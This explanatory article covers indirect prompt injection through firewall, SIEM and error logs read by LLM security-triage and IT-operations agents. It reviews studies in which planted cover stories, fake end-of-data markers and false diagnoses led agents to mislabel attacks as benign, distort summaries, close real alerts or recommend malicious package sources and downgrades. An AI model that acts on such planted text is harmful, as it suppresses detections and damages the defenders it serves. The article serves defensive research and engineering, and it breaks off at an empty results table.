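# Keeping attacker-written data apart from alerts and trusted sources in LLM security agents

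## Who writes the data a security agent reads

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. It works from logs, the records that machines and programs keep of their activity. *Build an SOC*, a guide from the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), lists servers, firewalls, web applications, antivirus software and industrial control systems as sources of logs. Together they produce far more than people can read line by line, so a SOC collects the logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores and searches them. The SIEM also correlates the logs, checks them against rules and puts out alerts, as David S explains in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which to close and which to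 pursue.

Most SOCs have too many alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a SIEM with badly tuned rules produces so many false alarms that analysts tire and miss real ones or reach them late. Organisations have therefore begun to hand part of the work to security agents, systems in which a language model reads security data and classifies, summarises, recommends or acts. An alert about an attack usually contains text that the attacker wrote. The agent's input still looks like controlled data because it comes from the organisation's own firewalls and servers, and the agent has no chat window open to the public.

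### From a blocked request to a prompt

In an invented example, an online shop runs behind a web application firewall, a filter that inspects each request before it reaches the shop's code. A stranger requests a product page and adds a fragment of database code to the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. This is an attempt at SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into an ordinary input field. A firewall rule matches the fragment, and the firewall refuses the request.

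It also writes a record. Cloudflare's *Firewall events*, the documentation for the records that Cloudflare's firewall exports, lists several dozen fields that such a record can hold. Here are seven of them with invented values:

```
RuleID:                  sqli-0417
Description:             SQL injection in query string
Action:                  block
ClientIP:                203.0.113.44
ClientRequestPath:       (text the visitor sent)
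ClientRequestQuery:      (text the visitor sent)
ClientRequestUserAgent:  (text the visitor sent)
```

The User-Agent header normally identifies a browser and its version, but the sender can enter a false name or put other text there instead.

The SIEM takes in this record and normalises it, since one product may call the source address "src_ip" and another may call it "sourceAddress". Suppose the SOC has a detection rule that fires when one address is blocked more than twenty times in five minutes, and the stranger's address has been blocked 37 times. The SIEM creates an alert with a title, a severity of "high" and a count of 37, and copies in some of the original fields so that an analyst can see what happened.

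Next the agent's code fetches the alert, turns it into text and places it in the model's prompt alongside the developer's instructions. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes this as a common design, in which the agent retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, puts them in the context and asks the model for a label, a summary or a recommended response. In the simplest version that Pandey and Bhujang built, the code turns each log into a series of "key=value" pairs, so a severity set by the defender and a path typed by a stranger appear side by side in one message. The firewall blocked the stranger's request from reaching the shop, but it also logged the request, and the log carried the stranger's text to the SOC.

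### One stream of tokens

Software turns the whole prompt into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text with a number each), not separate fields, and the model computes a likely next token from everything before it. Developers can mark parts of the prompt as system instructions, user message or tool output, but those marks are tokens in the same sequence. *ASIDE* (2025) locates the problem in the model's first layer, where an ordinary model gives a token the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation of instructions from data and introduced a test that measures, from a model's outputs alone, how well it keeps the two apart.

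Labels have some effect, but less than a developer would like. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes for a model's internal sense of who is speaking. They found that planted text occupies the same region of the model's internal representation as the role whose style it imitates, whatever label it carries. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would work. One of their attacks, which forges text in the style of the model's own reasoning, succeeded about 60% of the time against frontier models. They tested user prompts and tool outputs, not SIEM feeds. If the result carries over, a model could mistake a web path written like a security product's status message for a real one, even under the heading "ClientRequestPath".

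### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C attributes the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes two forms in its 2026 issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. In direct injection, the user types the malicious content into the system. In indirect injection, the system processes a web page, document or tool output that contains the malicious content.

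Early work on prompt injection assumed the direct form, in which the user attacks the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user. They planted text in material that an application would retrieve and showed that it could steer Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built. They compared this to running a stranger's program, because once a model acts on retrieved text, processing the text is much like executing it. They also distinguished passive delivery, which leaves text on a web page for a search to find, from active delivery, which sends it to the model, for example in an email that a security tool such as an automated spam detector will process.

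Injection through logs seems to differ only in degree from injection against the spam detector of 2023, although Pandey and Bhujang argue that it is a distinct subclass. They correctly note that an attacker on the web must place text where the victim will later look, whereas a SOC records attack traffic by design. Delivery takes no effort, and a single request carries both the intrusion attempt and the text meant to excuse it. Most of this was already true of the spam detector, since mail arrives unasked and the detector has to read a suspect message to judge it. The similarity matters more for defence than the difference, because neither system can be protected by having it skip hostile text.

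The term indirect prompt injection covers misleading claims as well as instructions. For example, an attacker can falsely state in the User-Agent that the request is part of an agreed security test, which gives the model a reason to call the request harmless.

### Three classes of field

How much a stranger can do with the shop's alert depends on the field.

| Class | In the shop's alert | What the stranger controls |
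|---|---|---|
| Written by the defender | Rule identifier, description, severity, action | Which of the defender's entries appear, but not their wording |
| Influenced within limits | Source address, event count, time | The value, inside a narrow format |
| Free text | Path, query string, User-Agent | Nearly every character |

The rule identifier is the safest kind of data in the alert because the defender wrote it before the attacker arrived. Attackers can still influence which identifier appears, since anyone who knows what a rule looks for can trigger it, and some attackers do so on purpose. But they can only choose among identifiers the defender wrote.

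The source address is hard to classify because senders only partly control it. A web request needs a two-way connection, so the sender cannot simply invent an address. But they can rent a server, go through a proxy or use a hijacked machine, and so have some choice over which address the defender sees. The request count is easier to control, since the sender could send 4,000 requests instead of 37. An address or a count has no room for a sentence, but either can mislead, and an agent that blocks addresses automatically could end up blocking one that matters to the defender. Many sites also sit behind a proxy and take the visitor's address from a forwarding header, which a visitor can also send. If the site accepts that header from anyone, a visitor can put any text in the source address field.

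Pandey and Bhujang list these kinds of free text: web addresses, User-Agents, the bodies of submitted forms, DNS queries (lookups of internet names), email headers and usernames tried at login prompts.

A field's class therefore depends on how its value was produced, which the column heading doesn't reliably show. Cloudflare's list includes a score for how likely a request is to contain prompt injection. The defender's software computes this score from the visitor's wording, so a visitor can probably change it by rephrasing. An agent's own summary is a worse case because, once saved to a case file, it looks like the defender's work even though free text may have shaped it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that planted content can persist in an agent's memory and reappear in later decisions.

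The classes of data also stop being separate once they are all in the prompt. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a 2025 post from a security company, demonstrates this. A consultant put text in the User-Agent of a web request and asked a model to summarise the log, and the summary gave the wrong source address. The stored log was still correct, since the User-Agent cannot overwrite the address field, but an analyst who read only the summary would have investigated the wrong machine. The same technique worked through a failed remote login and a failed Windows login, with a different model each time. These are single examples on unnamed models, so they show that the effect is possible but not how often it happens.

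### The same stranger in a chat box

If the shop also runs a customer-service chatbot, the stranger can write to both systems. Not all the differences between the two channels favour the defender.

Writing to the alert feed is about as easy as messaging a chatbot. A chatbot may require an account or limit the number of messages, while an attacker can write to the alert feed by sending any request that triggers a rule. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker with no credentials, no access to the internal network and no way to change a log once the SIEM has stored it. LevelBlue's web and remote-login examples fit that description. Its Windows example usually requires a foothold inside the network, because most organisations do not expose that login service to the internet.

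A chat box normally takes far more text than a log field, though log fields hold more than their documentation suggests. Common web servers refuse a User-Agent header beyond several thousand characters by default, but that is plenty for an injection. LevelBlue goes too far in concluding that an injection there can be as long as the attacker likes because the HTTP standard sets no maximum. For Windows usernames, the consultant found a documented limit of 20 characters, but when he tried 30, all 30 appeared in the event log. He then put 120 in the username and 120 in the domain field, and all 240 appeared. LevelBlue later reported that Microsoft did not consider the matter serious enough for immediate servicing. Length limits will stop a long document but not a sentence or two, and Pandey and Bhujang's payloads were short enough for typical log fields.

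Defenders have an advantage because attackers who write into logs get little feedback. A chat user reads each answer and adjusts the next attempt, while someone who writes into a log sees a block page but not the agent's verdict. Retrying takes almost no effort, but a burst of retries raises the event count and may bring in a human. Attackers can still learn something about the verdict if their address stays unblocked after a noisy attack, and those with a copy of a similar product can test attacks on it first. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and advises defenders to log failed tool calls, which may expose an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

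The alert feed should rank below the chat user as a source of instructions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers build an instruction hierarchy into their models, which sets priorities when the developer's instructions conflict with those of untrusted users and third parties, and text in a log is third-party text. But the feed ranks far above the chat user as a source of facts. A chatbot has good reason to doubt a customer who claims to be the shop's manager, whereas a triage agent receives the log as its evidence, usually with a system prompt to that effect, and would be useless if it doubted every field. A false claim in a path is therefore more likely to be believed. How much more likely is still a guess, because Pandey and Bhujang tested only log fields and did not run the same text through a chat box.

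Finally, fooling a security agent through its alert feed is more dangerous than fooling a chatbot. A fooled chatbot mostly gives a bad answer to the person who fooled it, unless its owner has connected it to refunds or customer records. A fooled security agent harms the defender. It may call a real attack harmless or leave it out (suppression), or, if it can act, cut off the defender's own systems (false containment). SOCs already automate such actions through SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which run prepared playbooks. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among these actions. It also warns that, even without an attacker, a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate legitimate systems.

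### Trusted container, untrusted contents

Many people regard agents inside an organisation as safer. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, for example, describes externally facing agents that deal with public channels as "more exposed to untrusted inputs", while agents within the organisation may pose insider threats.

The operator of an internal agent decides which systems feed it. The people who query it have accounts and can lose their jobs for misusing it, and outsiders cannot query it. These are good reasons to trust the agent's input, and they are sufficient for an agent that answers questions from the staff handbook.

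A SOC agent runs inside the organization but reads text written by outsiders. The brief lists tool outputs among the carriers of indirect injection and says elsewhere that the use of agents in SOC workflows may spread, but it does not connect the two. An alert can come from a trusted source and still contain untrusted text. The SIEM can confirm that the record came from the shop's firewall over an authenticated connection. David S adds that some SIEM tools offer cryptographic validation, which shows whether anyone has tampered with the logs since. The shop's alert passes both checks with the stranger's text intact, because the firewall recorded what the stranger sent. It should do so exactly, since a log with a cleaned-up path would be worse evidence.

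For *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the agent's verdict. The agent's written reasoning stayed coherent when this happened, so a supervisor who checked the reasoning would find nothing wrong. Wilson concludes that SOCs should watch first for silent closures, where the agent closes an alert and nobody reviews it again. The abstract gives no figures for how often the verdict changed.

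A log pipeline may alter or remove planted text before an agent reads it. Parsers cut long fields, rewrite odd characters and drop unused columns. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs with a program, and they concede that such quirks of real logs could help or hinder an attack. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from Salesforce at the same conference, Seymour studied this problem in a real enterprise pipeline. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then planted content in each to see whether it reached and steered the agents built on top. The possible results he lists are suppressed detections, decoy investigations, agents unable to finish an analysis, and tool calls chosen by the attacker. In the abstract, he promises to separate realistic impacts from theoretical ones, and defences that work from those that only appear to. The abstract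 includes no list of fields or success rates, and no fuller account seems to be public. Its wording implies that some everyday fields in a production system do carry planted text through to the agents, but another SOC can't use it to estimate its own risk.

### Whether anyone can fix it

The NCSC published its position in December 2025, in a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, in which "there is only ever 'next token'", and writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

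His certainty varies slightly across the post. That sentence begins with "very possible" and the summary has "a good chance", but in between he states outright that the risk cannot be mitigated. The more careful wording fits his argument better, because it concerns how current models work. *ASIDE* proposes changing this by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so that the network receives the same word in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating the pretraining. Models with the change scored better on separation even without dedicated safety training, but they still fall far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

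Even perfect separation of instructions from data would solve only part of the SOC's problem, because the data can be false. A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from running as a command, but the visitor can still enter a false name. Similarly, a triage agent that never followed instructions in a log could still be misled by false statements there, because it has to draw conclusions from what the log contains.

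David C advises against treating prompt injection as a bug that will eventually be patched. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He thinks marking off data in the prompt makes attacks harder, but filtering known bad phrases does little because an attacker can always rephrase. He recommends relying mainly on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and says a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

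He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The stranger in the example was allowed to request pages from a shop. An agent that has just read the stranger's path would therefore not be allowed to close the alert or block an address, which are the jobs the SOC bought it for. To follow the rule, the SOC must either leave those decisions to people or separate the part of the system that reads from the part that acts.

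## An alert-triage assistant with raw logs in its prompt

The cautious way to follow Willison and Bista's rule is to let the model only advise and leave every decision to people. Pandey and Bhujang tested an assistant like this, in which the model reads logs and writes text for an analyst. It has no tools, so it cannot close an alert, block an address or run a command. An attacker can still distort its assessment, and an analyst who believes a false "benign" verdict may never open the log.

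### The experiment

Like the stranger at the online shop, the attacker knows that a language model will eventually read the logs but has not seen its prompt. Pandey and Bhujang gave the model three tasks: labelling each log, summarising the incident, and recommending a response. The attacker succeeds if the model labels the log "benign", omits or plays down the attack in the summary, or recommends doing nothing.

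For each task a program generated 200 logs, 80 of them harmless and 120 malicious. The malicious ones recorded familiar attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing with stolen credentials, and DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data inside DNS queries. The researchers then appended a short text to one attacker-controlled field of each malicious log, chosen at random. They used four kinds of text:

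- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions and call the log benign.
- A persona hijack claims to come from someone in authority, for instance a SOC administrator who has already cleared the entry.
- Context manipulation imitates the structure around the log, with a fake marker for the end of the data followed by a finished verdict.
- An obfuscated payload presents an override as if it were encoded data.

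The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. It ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next token each time.

The experiment tested four defence modes. The plain prompt gave the model a role and a string of "key=value" pairs. The tagged prompt wrapped each field in a named tag and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The third mode added a keyword scrubber, which replaced likely injection text with a placeholder before the model saw it. The fourth mode kept the tags, dropped the scrubber and forced the output into a template, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations. Combining the four defences with four attacks and three tasks gave 48 conditions.

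### Labels and summaries

Direct overrides and obfuscated payloads never changed a label from malicious to benign, under any defence. These zeros double as a control. The model could evidently recognise the malicious logs with irrelevant text stuck to them, so its failures elsewhere come from what the text said. The other two attacks did much better, as these success rates from Pandey and Bhujang show:

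| Defence | False authority: label | False authority: summary | False authority: advice | Imitated structure: label | Imitated structure: summary | Imitated structure: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and scrubber | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Tags and output template | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

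Each figure is based on 120 malicious logs and has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences between cells could be due to chance.

Imitated structure distorted 17% of labels and 96% of summaries under the plain prompt. In one example, the model summarised a log containing an obvious SQL injection as routine application traffic. A label is a single decision that a clear attack signature can settle, but planted text can shift a summary at several points, because the model has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt. A fake end marker followed by a verdict also gives the model a conclusion to repeat.

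Differences in scoring could explain some of the gap. A label counted as a failure only if it read "benign", while a summary failed if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or reached a benign judgment that the log contradicted. But in every classification condition, fewer than 8% of labels were softened without reading "benign". Counting those as failures would raise the 17% to about 25% at most, still far below 96%.

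Distorted summaries are also harder to catch automatically. Pandey and Bhujang report that under the plain prompt with imitated structure, 96% of summaries were distorted but none were explicitly labelled benign. A monitor that searched for that label would have missed nearly all of the distorted ones. The zero figure may not be exact, because their own example of a successful attack contains the statement that the log "has been classified as benign". Even so, a search for the label could miss summaries that mislead by leaving something out.

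Summaries are not the weaker task for every attack. With the plain prompt, false authority worked better on labels (68%) than on summaries (49%). Tagging cut the rate to 15% for labels but only to 44% for summaries. One likely reason is that the tag only marks a field as data, and a summary is meant to report data. The model can therefore treat a planted sentence about an approved test as data rather than as an instruction, and still report it as fact.

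Scrubbing had its clearest effect on imitated structure, where it reduced distorted summaries from 75% to 27% and bad advice from 37% to 8%. Fake markers are distinctive strings, so they are easy to filter. The test favors the filter, though, because the same researchers wrote both the filter and the attacks. A real attacker can reword the text or split it up. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) split a planted text across several log entries, so a filter that checked one entry at a time processed only fragments. The model read the entries together, and the attack succeeded 76.4% of the time.

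### Recomputing the average

Pandey and Bhujang report that average attack success fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with output templates, which they call their strongest defence. The averages include all four attack classes in equal proportion. For labels under the plain prompt, the calculation is:

(0 + 68 + 17 + 0) / 4 = 21.25%

The two attack classes that worked had an average success rate of 42.5%, and including the two that never worked halves that average. An attacker would have no reason to divide attempts evenly among four classes when two of them always fail.

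Across all three tasks, false authority and imitated structure average 50.5% with the plain prompt and 23.5% with output templates. The templates cut the average by a little over half, about the same proportion as in the published figures, but the remaining risk is twice as high.

Leaving out the weak attack classes also changes which defence ranks first. Templates beat scrubbing in the published averages (11.8% to 13.2%), but for the two attacks that worked, scrubbing averages 22.5% and templates 23.5%. That difference is too small to matter, but there is no longer a basis for calling templates the strongest defence. Templates led in the published averages because they also stopped the few direct overrides that had affected summaries and advice.

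Even these averages make the defences look stronger than they are, since an attacker who can test on a similar product will use whichever text works best. Against templates, the best attack distorted 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. For labels, tagging alone worked at least as well as tagging with anything added.

### Output templates and false authority

A template restricts what the model can write, but only after the model has read the log. If the model accepts a false claim in the log that the security team approved the request, it can still answer "benign" and recommend no action, because the template permits both.

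Templates do help when the attacker needs particular words in the output. The Emerging Evaluations Project, in *The blind sentinel*, planted text in the User-Agent field and got log summaries with an instruction for the analyst to contact the attacker's email address. A template would have blocked this attack because none of its prewritten sentences would contain that address. Templates help much less when the attacker only needs the model to pick the wrong sentence from the list.

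That explains why templates might fail to improve on tagging, but not why they did worse against false authority. With templates, the assistant labelled about 40 of 120 malicious logs benign (33%), compared with 18 (15%) with tagging alone. That gap is too large to put down to chance.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the model to a binary choice led it to label more logs "benign", but their description of the method lists three permitted labels, including "suspicious". If the softened labels they counted were the "suspicious" ones, there were also too few doubtful cases to explain the change, because fewer than 8% of malicious logs fell into that group while benign labels rose by 18 percentage points.

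How they applied the template may matter more. They describe it as a constraint applied after the model responds. If the prompt was otherwise identical to the tagged one, a model at temperature 0 should have given almost the same answers, and the extra benign labels would have come from the code that converted answers into labels. If the prompt instead listed the permitted outputs, the new wording may have changed the model's judgment. The published results are consistent with both explanations.

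Templates aren't always harmful. For imitated structure, they left labels unchanged and reduced the share of distorted summaries from 75% under tagging to 38%. But a SOC that adds a template to a tagged prompt should test the combination, because a second defence may also reduce protection.

A label-only template can also discard a useful warning in the model's description. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a blog post by a security researcher, tested several small open models on eight planted texts in log fields. Google's Gemma 4 26B described one DNS query as suspicious and noted that the name contained instructions, but wrongly labelled the event informational. A model from another vendor correctly described an exploit that was stealing a password file, but also labelled it informational. A person comparing the description with the label would notice the contradiction,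 and ordinary code might catch some cases. With only eight texts and one or two runs per model, the test is too small to show how common this is.

### What the tests leave out

The experiment tested one small model, gpt-4o-mini, at one point in time, and such results age quickly. The study also included a mock analyst, a program that imitated a model's decisions using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs under the plain prompt, but they suppressed none when the real model was tested. The gpt-4o-mini results may likewise be a poor guide to how current models behave.

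The 0% result for obfuscated payloads is almost worthless as evidence of how the model would treat encoded messages, because the researchers put the name of an encoding scheme in front of readable text without encoding the text itself. The text also included the phrase that safety training targets most often, which may be why the attack failed.

Every attack text was fixed in advance, and the logs were synthetic. The model also judged each log separately, while a deployed assistant often summarises a batch. Emerging Evaluations Project varied the batch size in 2,250 runs on five small open models. One poisoned entry among ten logs succeeded in 60.4% of runs. Among 50 logs, the entry reached the model every time but never succeeded. Among 100, the search step that picks logs for the prompt left the entry out, so those runs did not test the model's resistance to it.

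The overall success rate of 16.1% includes those empty cases and has the same weakness as the average above. A large batch is not a dependable defence either, because analysts narrow their searches to a few suspicious entries, which are likely to include an attack.

Across the five models, the average attack success rate ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A low rate may mean that a model resists planted instructions, or only that it follows all instructions badly. Wolf Solutions first credited one model with resisting all eight attacks, then found that the model's output was too broken for it to have followed any instructions.

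### Results on newer models

In 2026, Karanjai and colleagues ran a larger test on three production models, using 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. The attacks tried to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Combining input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks cut the success rate to 8.4%. This supports Pandey and Bhujang's broad finding that layered defences stop most attacks but not all.

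*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a very different result for fixed attacks. Canale simulated a company of 200 people and had Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 triage its alerts. The prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and to return one of three verdicts, a confidence score, the events it relied on and a short summary. He ran each case with and without planted text. Overrides, fake tool calls and similar strings made flash-lite close one attack that it would otherwise have kept, but they did not make Gemini 4 close any. The planted text sometimes made Gemini 4 judge a case more suspicious.

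The two studies measured different things. The 83.4% comes from undefended models and includes goals other than a false verdict, whereas Canale warned his models and counted only closed cases. His result agrees with the zeros for direct overrides on gpt-4o-mini. It doesn't show whether imitated structure still distorts summaries, because he scored only the verdict.

Attackers who adapted did better. In a second experiment, Canale had another model write the planted text, see only the verdict and try again:

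| Target | Attacks closed with no planted text | Others closed after one attempt | Others closed after further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% within eight |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% within four |

The texts that worked contained a cover story, such as an approved debugging session, a routine health check or a maintenance ticket. They relied on the false authority that Pandey and Bhujang describe, but contained no commands. The warning in the prompt did not stop them from working.

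Real attackers rarely see the verdict, but the eight-attempt figure for Gemini 4 did not depend on such feedback because every success came on the first attempt. The 17% is very uncertain, since it represents only four cases out of 24. More than 80% of attempts backfired and led the model to call the case malicious, so an attacker who keeps guessing would give the SOC extra evidence.

The first column matters as much as the attack results because it shows that both models closed real attacks even without planted text. In a separate run on simulated alerts without injections, Gemini 4 removed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, and flash-lite did so for 17. The logs in the gpt-4o-mini study were easier to classify, since each malicious entry showed a textbook attack. Canale mixed attacks with legitimate work that resembles them, including emergency maintenance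 and new software. A cover story is more useful to an attacker there because similar alerts can have innocent causes.

A false verdict on one log also doesn't necessarily hide an intrusion. Pandey and Bhujang scored logs separately, but an attack usually leaves several, and an attacker may not be able to write to all of them. Canale tested this by placing Gemini 4 at the end of a longer pipeline, in which ordinary code first decided which alerts the model was allowed to close. The adaptive attacker tried to get Gemini 4 to close a chosen alert in each of seven attacks and succeeded in two. Both of those attacks still reached the analysts through another alert that the planted text could not affect.

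## An operations agent misled through error logs

An assistant that only writes text can hide an attack, but agents in IT operations, the work of keeping an organisation's systems running, can often install software. The field is called AIOps (AI for IT operations). In an interview for CyberWire's *Research Saturday 11.1.25* (2025), Dario Pasquini of RSAC Labs dates the term to 2016, when it mainly meant using machine learning to spot anomalies. It now also covers language-model agents that diagnose and repair failing services.

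In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (August 2025, then USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues made operations agents recommend harmful repairs by causing errors on a website from the outside. Their defence, which removes visitors' text from the logs before the agent reads them, stopped every attack they ran. The attack probably carries over to a SOC, but the defence may not, because it assumes that visitors' text contributes little to a diagnosis.

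### From alert to repair

An operations agent works in three stages. First, an alert usually activates it, though some agents run on a schedule or start when a person files a ticket. The agent then analyses the incident by querying telemetry over several rounds. Telemetry includes logs, metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use) and traces, which follow one request through all the services that handle it. Finally, the agent submits a root cause and a fix. In some deployments an engineer reviews and applies the fix, while in others a second agent applies it through a command line.

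Pasquini and colleagues point out that earlier research on these agents assumed telemetry was trustworthy. That is reasonable for ordinary faults, such as a failed disk or a mistyped setting, because they do not come with misleading explanations. Two earlier teams had manipulated telemetry to mislead automated network defences, but they assumed the attacker already had privileged access to the target. Pasquini and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary visitor who does not know which model the agent uses or which inputs end up in its logs. The attack requires only a public interface and at least one kind of record that stores something visitors send.

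Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field up to August 2026 in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner evidence for the agents that could do the most damage, those that change configurations or run without a person in the loop.

### Errors that carry text and raise the alert

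Developers log failures in more detail than successes, because an engineer fixing a failure needs to know what the user sent. A failed request is therefore a good way for an attacker to get text into a log. Pasquini and colleagues automated this in a tool called AIOpsDoom. Its crawler browses the site and records which requests the site accepts. Its fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors, repeats those requests with the attacker's text in the form fields, cookies and headers, and also asks for pages that do not exist.

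In one run against SocialNet, a demonstration social network with more than twenty services, the tool sent 120 requests and produced 29 tainted records, meaning records that contained the planted text. Some came from requests for a missing page, because the web server logged the requested path and the header naming the referring page. Others came from an attempt to follow a nonexistent user, because the application logged the username.

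The same errors, produced by the fuzzer's failed requests, also activated the agent by triggering an alert. The researchers had set the alert to fire when the application returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds, counting both 404s (page not found) and 500s (internal failure).

This alert is authentic, and an agent that checked its source would confirm that. The defender wrote the rule, the monitoring system counted correctly, and the errors really happened. But the attacker chose when the alert would fire and what it would be about, and had already left an explanation in the logs. The alert also sets the agent's task, which is now to explain a rise in errors. The correct explanation is that somebody is requesting pages that do not exist.

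The attacker can just as easily trigger a different alert. In the extended version of the paper, posted in 2025, Pasquini and colleagues used an alert for more than 30 failed logins in a minute. They sent more requests to the login page and planted an explanation about logins instead of missing pages. The attack worked in all ten runs.

The attack can work without triggering an alert. In a test of the agent and model that had been hardest to fool, the agent ran on a schedule and looked for anything unusual. The attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs. The fuzzer had left plenty of unusual activity for the agent to find.

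### A false diagnosis instead of a command

In the SocialNet run, an agent based on GPT-4o listed the available metrics and read three of them: network errors, dropped packets and memory. None showed a clear problem. It then fetched the web server's logs, which contained planted text that attributed the errors to an encryption incompatibility and recommended an upgrade from a package source the attacker had chosen. The agent accepted both this explanation and the recommended fix.

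Pasquini and colleagues published some of the agent's written reasoning from before and after it read those logs. Beforehand, it planned to examine the web server and listed several other services that might hold clues. Afterwards, it wrote that it had identified the cause from the logs and that the next step was to submit the answer.

The diagnosis was poor because a server sends a 404 after it has received a request, and an encryption mismatch would normally break the connection before then. The advice also appeared in the middle of an error message, in place of a username, where a log would not usually contain repair instructions.

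Pasquini and colleagues call this technique "adversarial reward-hacking". In machine learning, reward hacking means meeting a stated objective through a shortcut that the designers did not intend. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut by planting text that gives a plausible cause for the errors and a matching fix, so an agent that accepts the text can finish its task at once. The name is a loose fit, and "false diagnosis" describes the attack at least as well, because nothing computes a reward while the agent is working and the experiments do not establish that the agent accepts the text because it saves effort.

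Developers train models to resist commands to drop their task. A false diagnosis in the error logs contains no such command. It misleads the agent about what is wrong with the website, so the agent recommends the attacker's package while still trying to repair the site.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection openings from public sources, each followed by the same kind of harmful fix. They tried each opening three times on SocialNet with GPT-4o and an agent design called ReAct. None worked. The agent identified the records as malicious in 53.6% of cases and ignored the planted text in another 42.9%. With false diagnoses, the same agent had recommended the attacker's fix in all 15 runs.

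This agrees with the failure of direct overrides in the gpt-4o-mini experiment, although the comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the false diagnosis. Several of the standard openings were written for chatbots and involve novels or role-playing games, which look absurd in a server log. Their failure shows that off-the-shelf commands don't work here, but a command written for an operations agent might do better. The distinction between a claim and a command is also blurred, because AIOpsDoom attaches short labels that present the planted text as a hint or a solution. Pasquini and colleagues observed that these labels helped, especially against more capable models.

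### True details in a false report

The agent's final report gave the exact distribution and version of the web server, which the attacker's text had not supplied. Agents often added such local details. Pasquini and colleagues consider this dangerous because the details make a false diagnosis look like the result of an investigation.

An engineer who checks the version number will find it correct. This shows that the agent looked at the right server, but not that this version caused the errors. A reviewer in a hurry will probably check the facts that are quick to check, and those are true. Testing the causal claim takes longer, and the team used an agent to avoid that work.

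Pasquini and colleagues add that such details are not publicly available, but that is doubtful for this version number. The texts they generated for the failed-login attack contain the same number, and their generator takes its information from a port scan, which probes a server from outside. An attacker could therefore have included the number from the start. Because it is correct, it would reassure a reviewer wherever it came from.

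They did not test this on human reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown. But as with Wilson's triage agent, reading the agent's explanation is a weak check on its conclusion.

### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues ran their main evaluation on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents: SocialNet, AstronomyShop and HotelReservation. They tested two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash adds workflow supervision and can take past failures into account. Each design ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to make the agent apply one of three fixes: adding a malicious package source, downgrading a service to a version with known vulnerabilities, or weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations was run five times, for a total of 180 trials.

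The agent recommended the attacker's fix in 90% of cases. The downgrade succeeded most often, at 93%, perhaps because rolling back a recent update is a normal response to an outage. The other two fixes each succeeded 88% of the time. Agent design made little difference, with success rates of 91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash.

The per-configuration results in the extended version, added up by model and application, show where the attack had trouble:

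| Model | SocialNet | AstronomyShop | HotelReservation |
|---|---|---|---|
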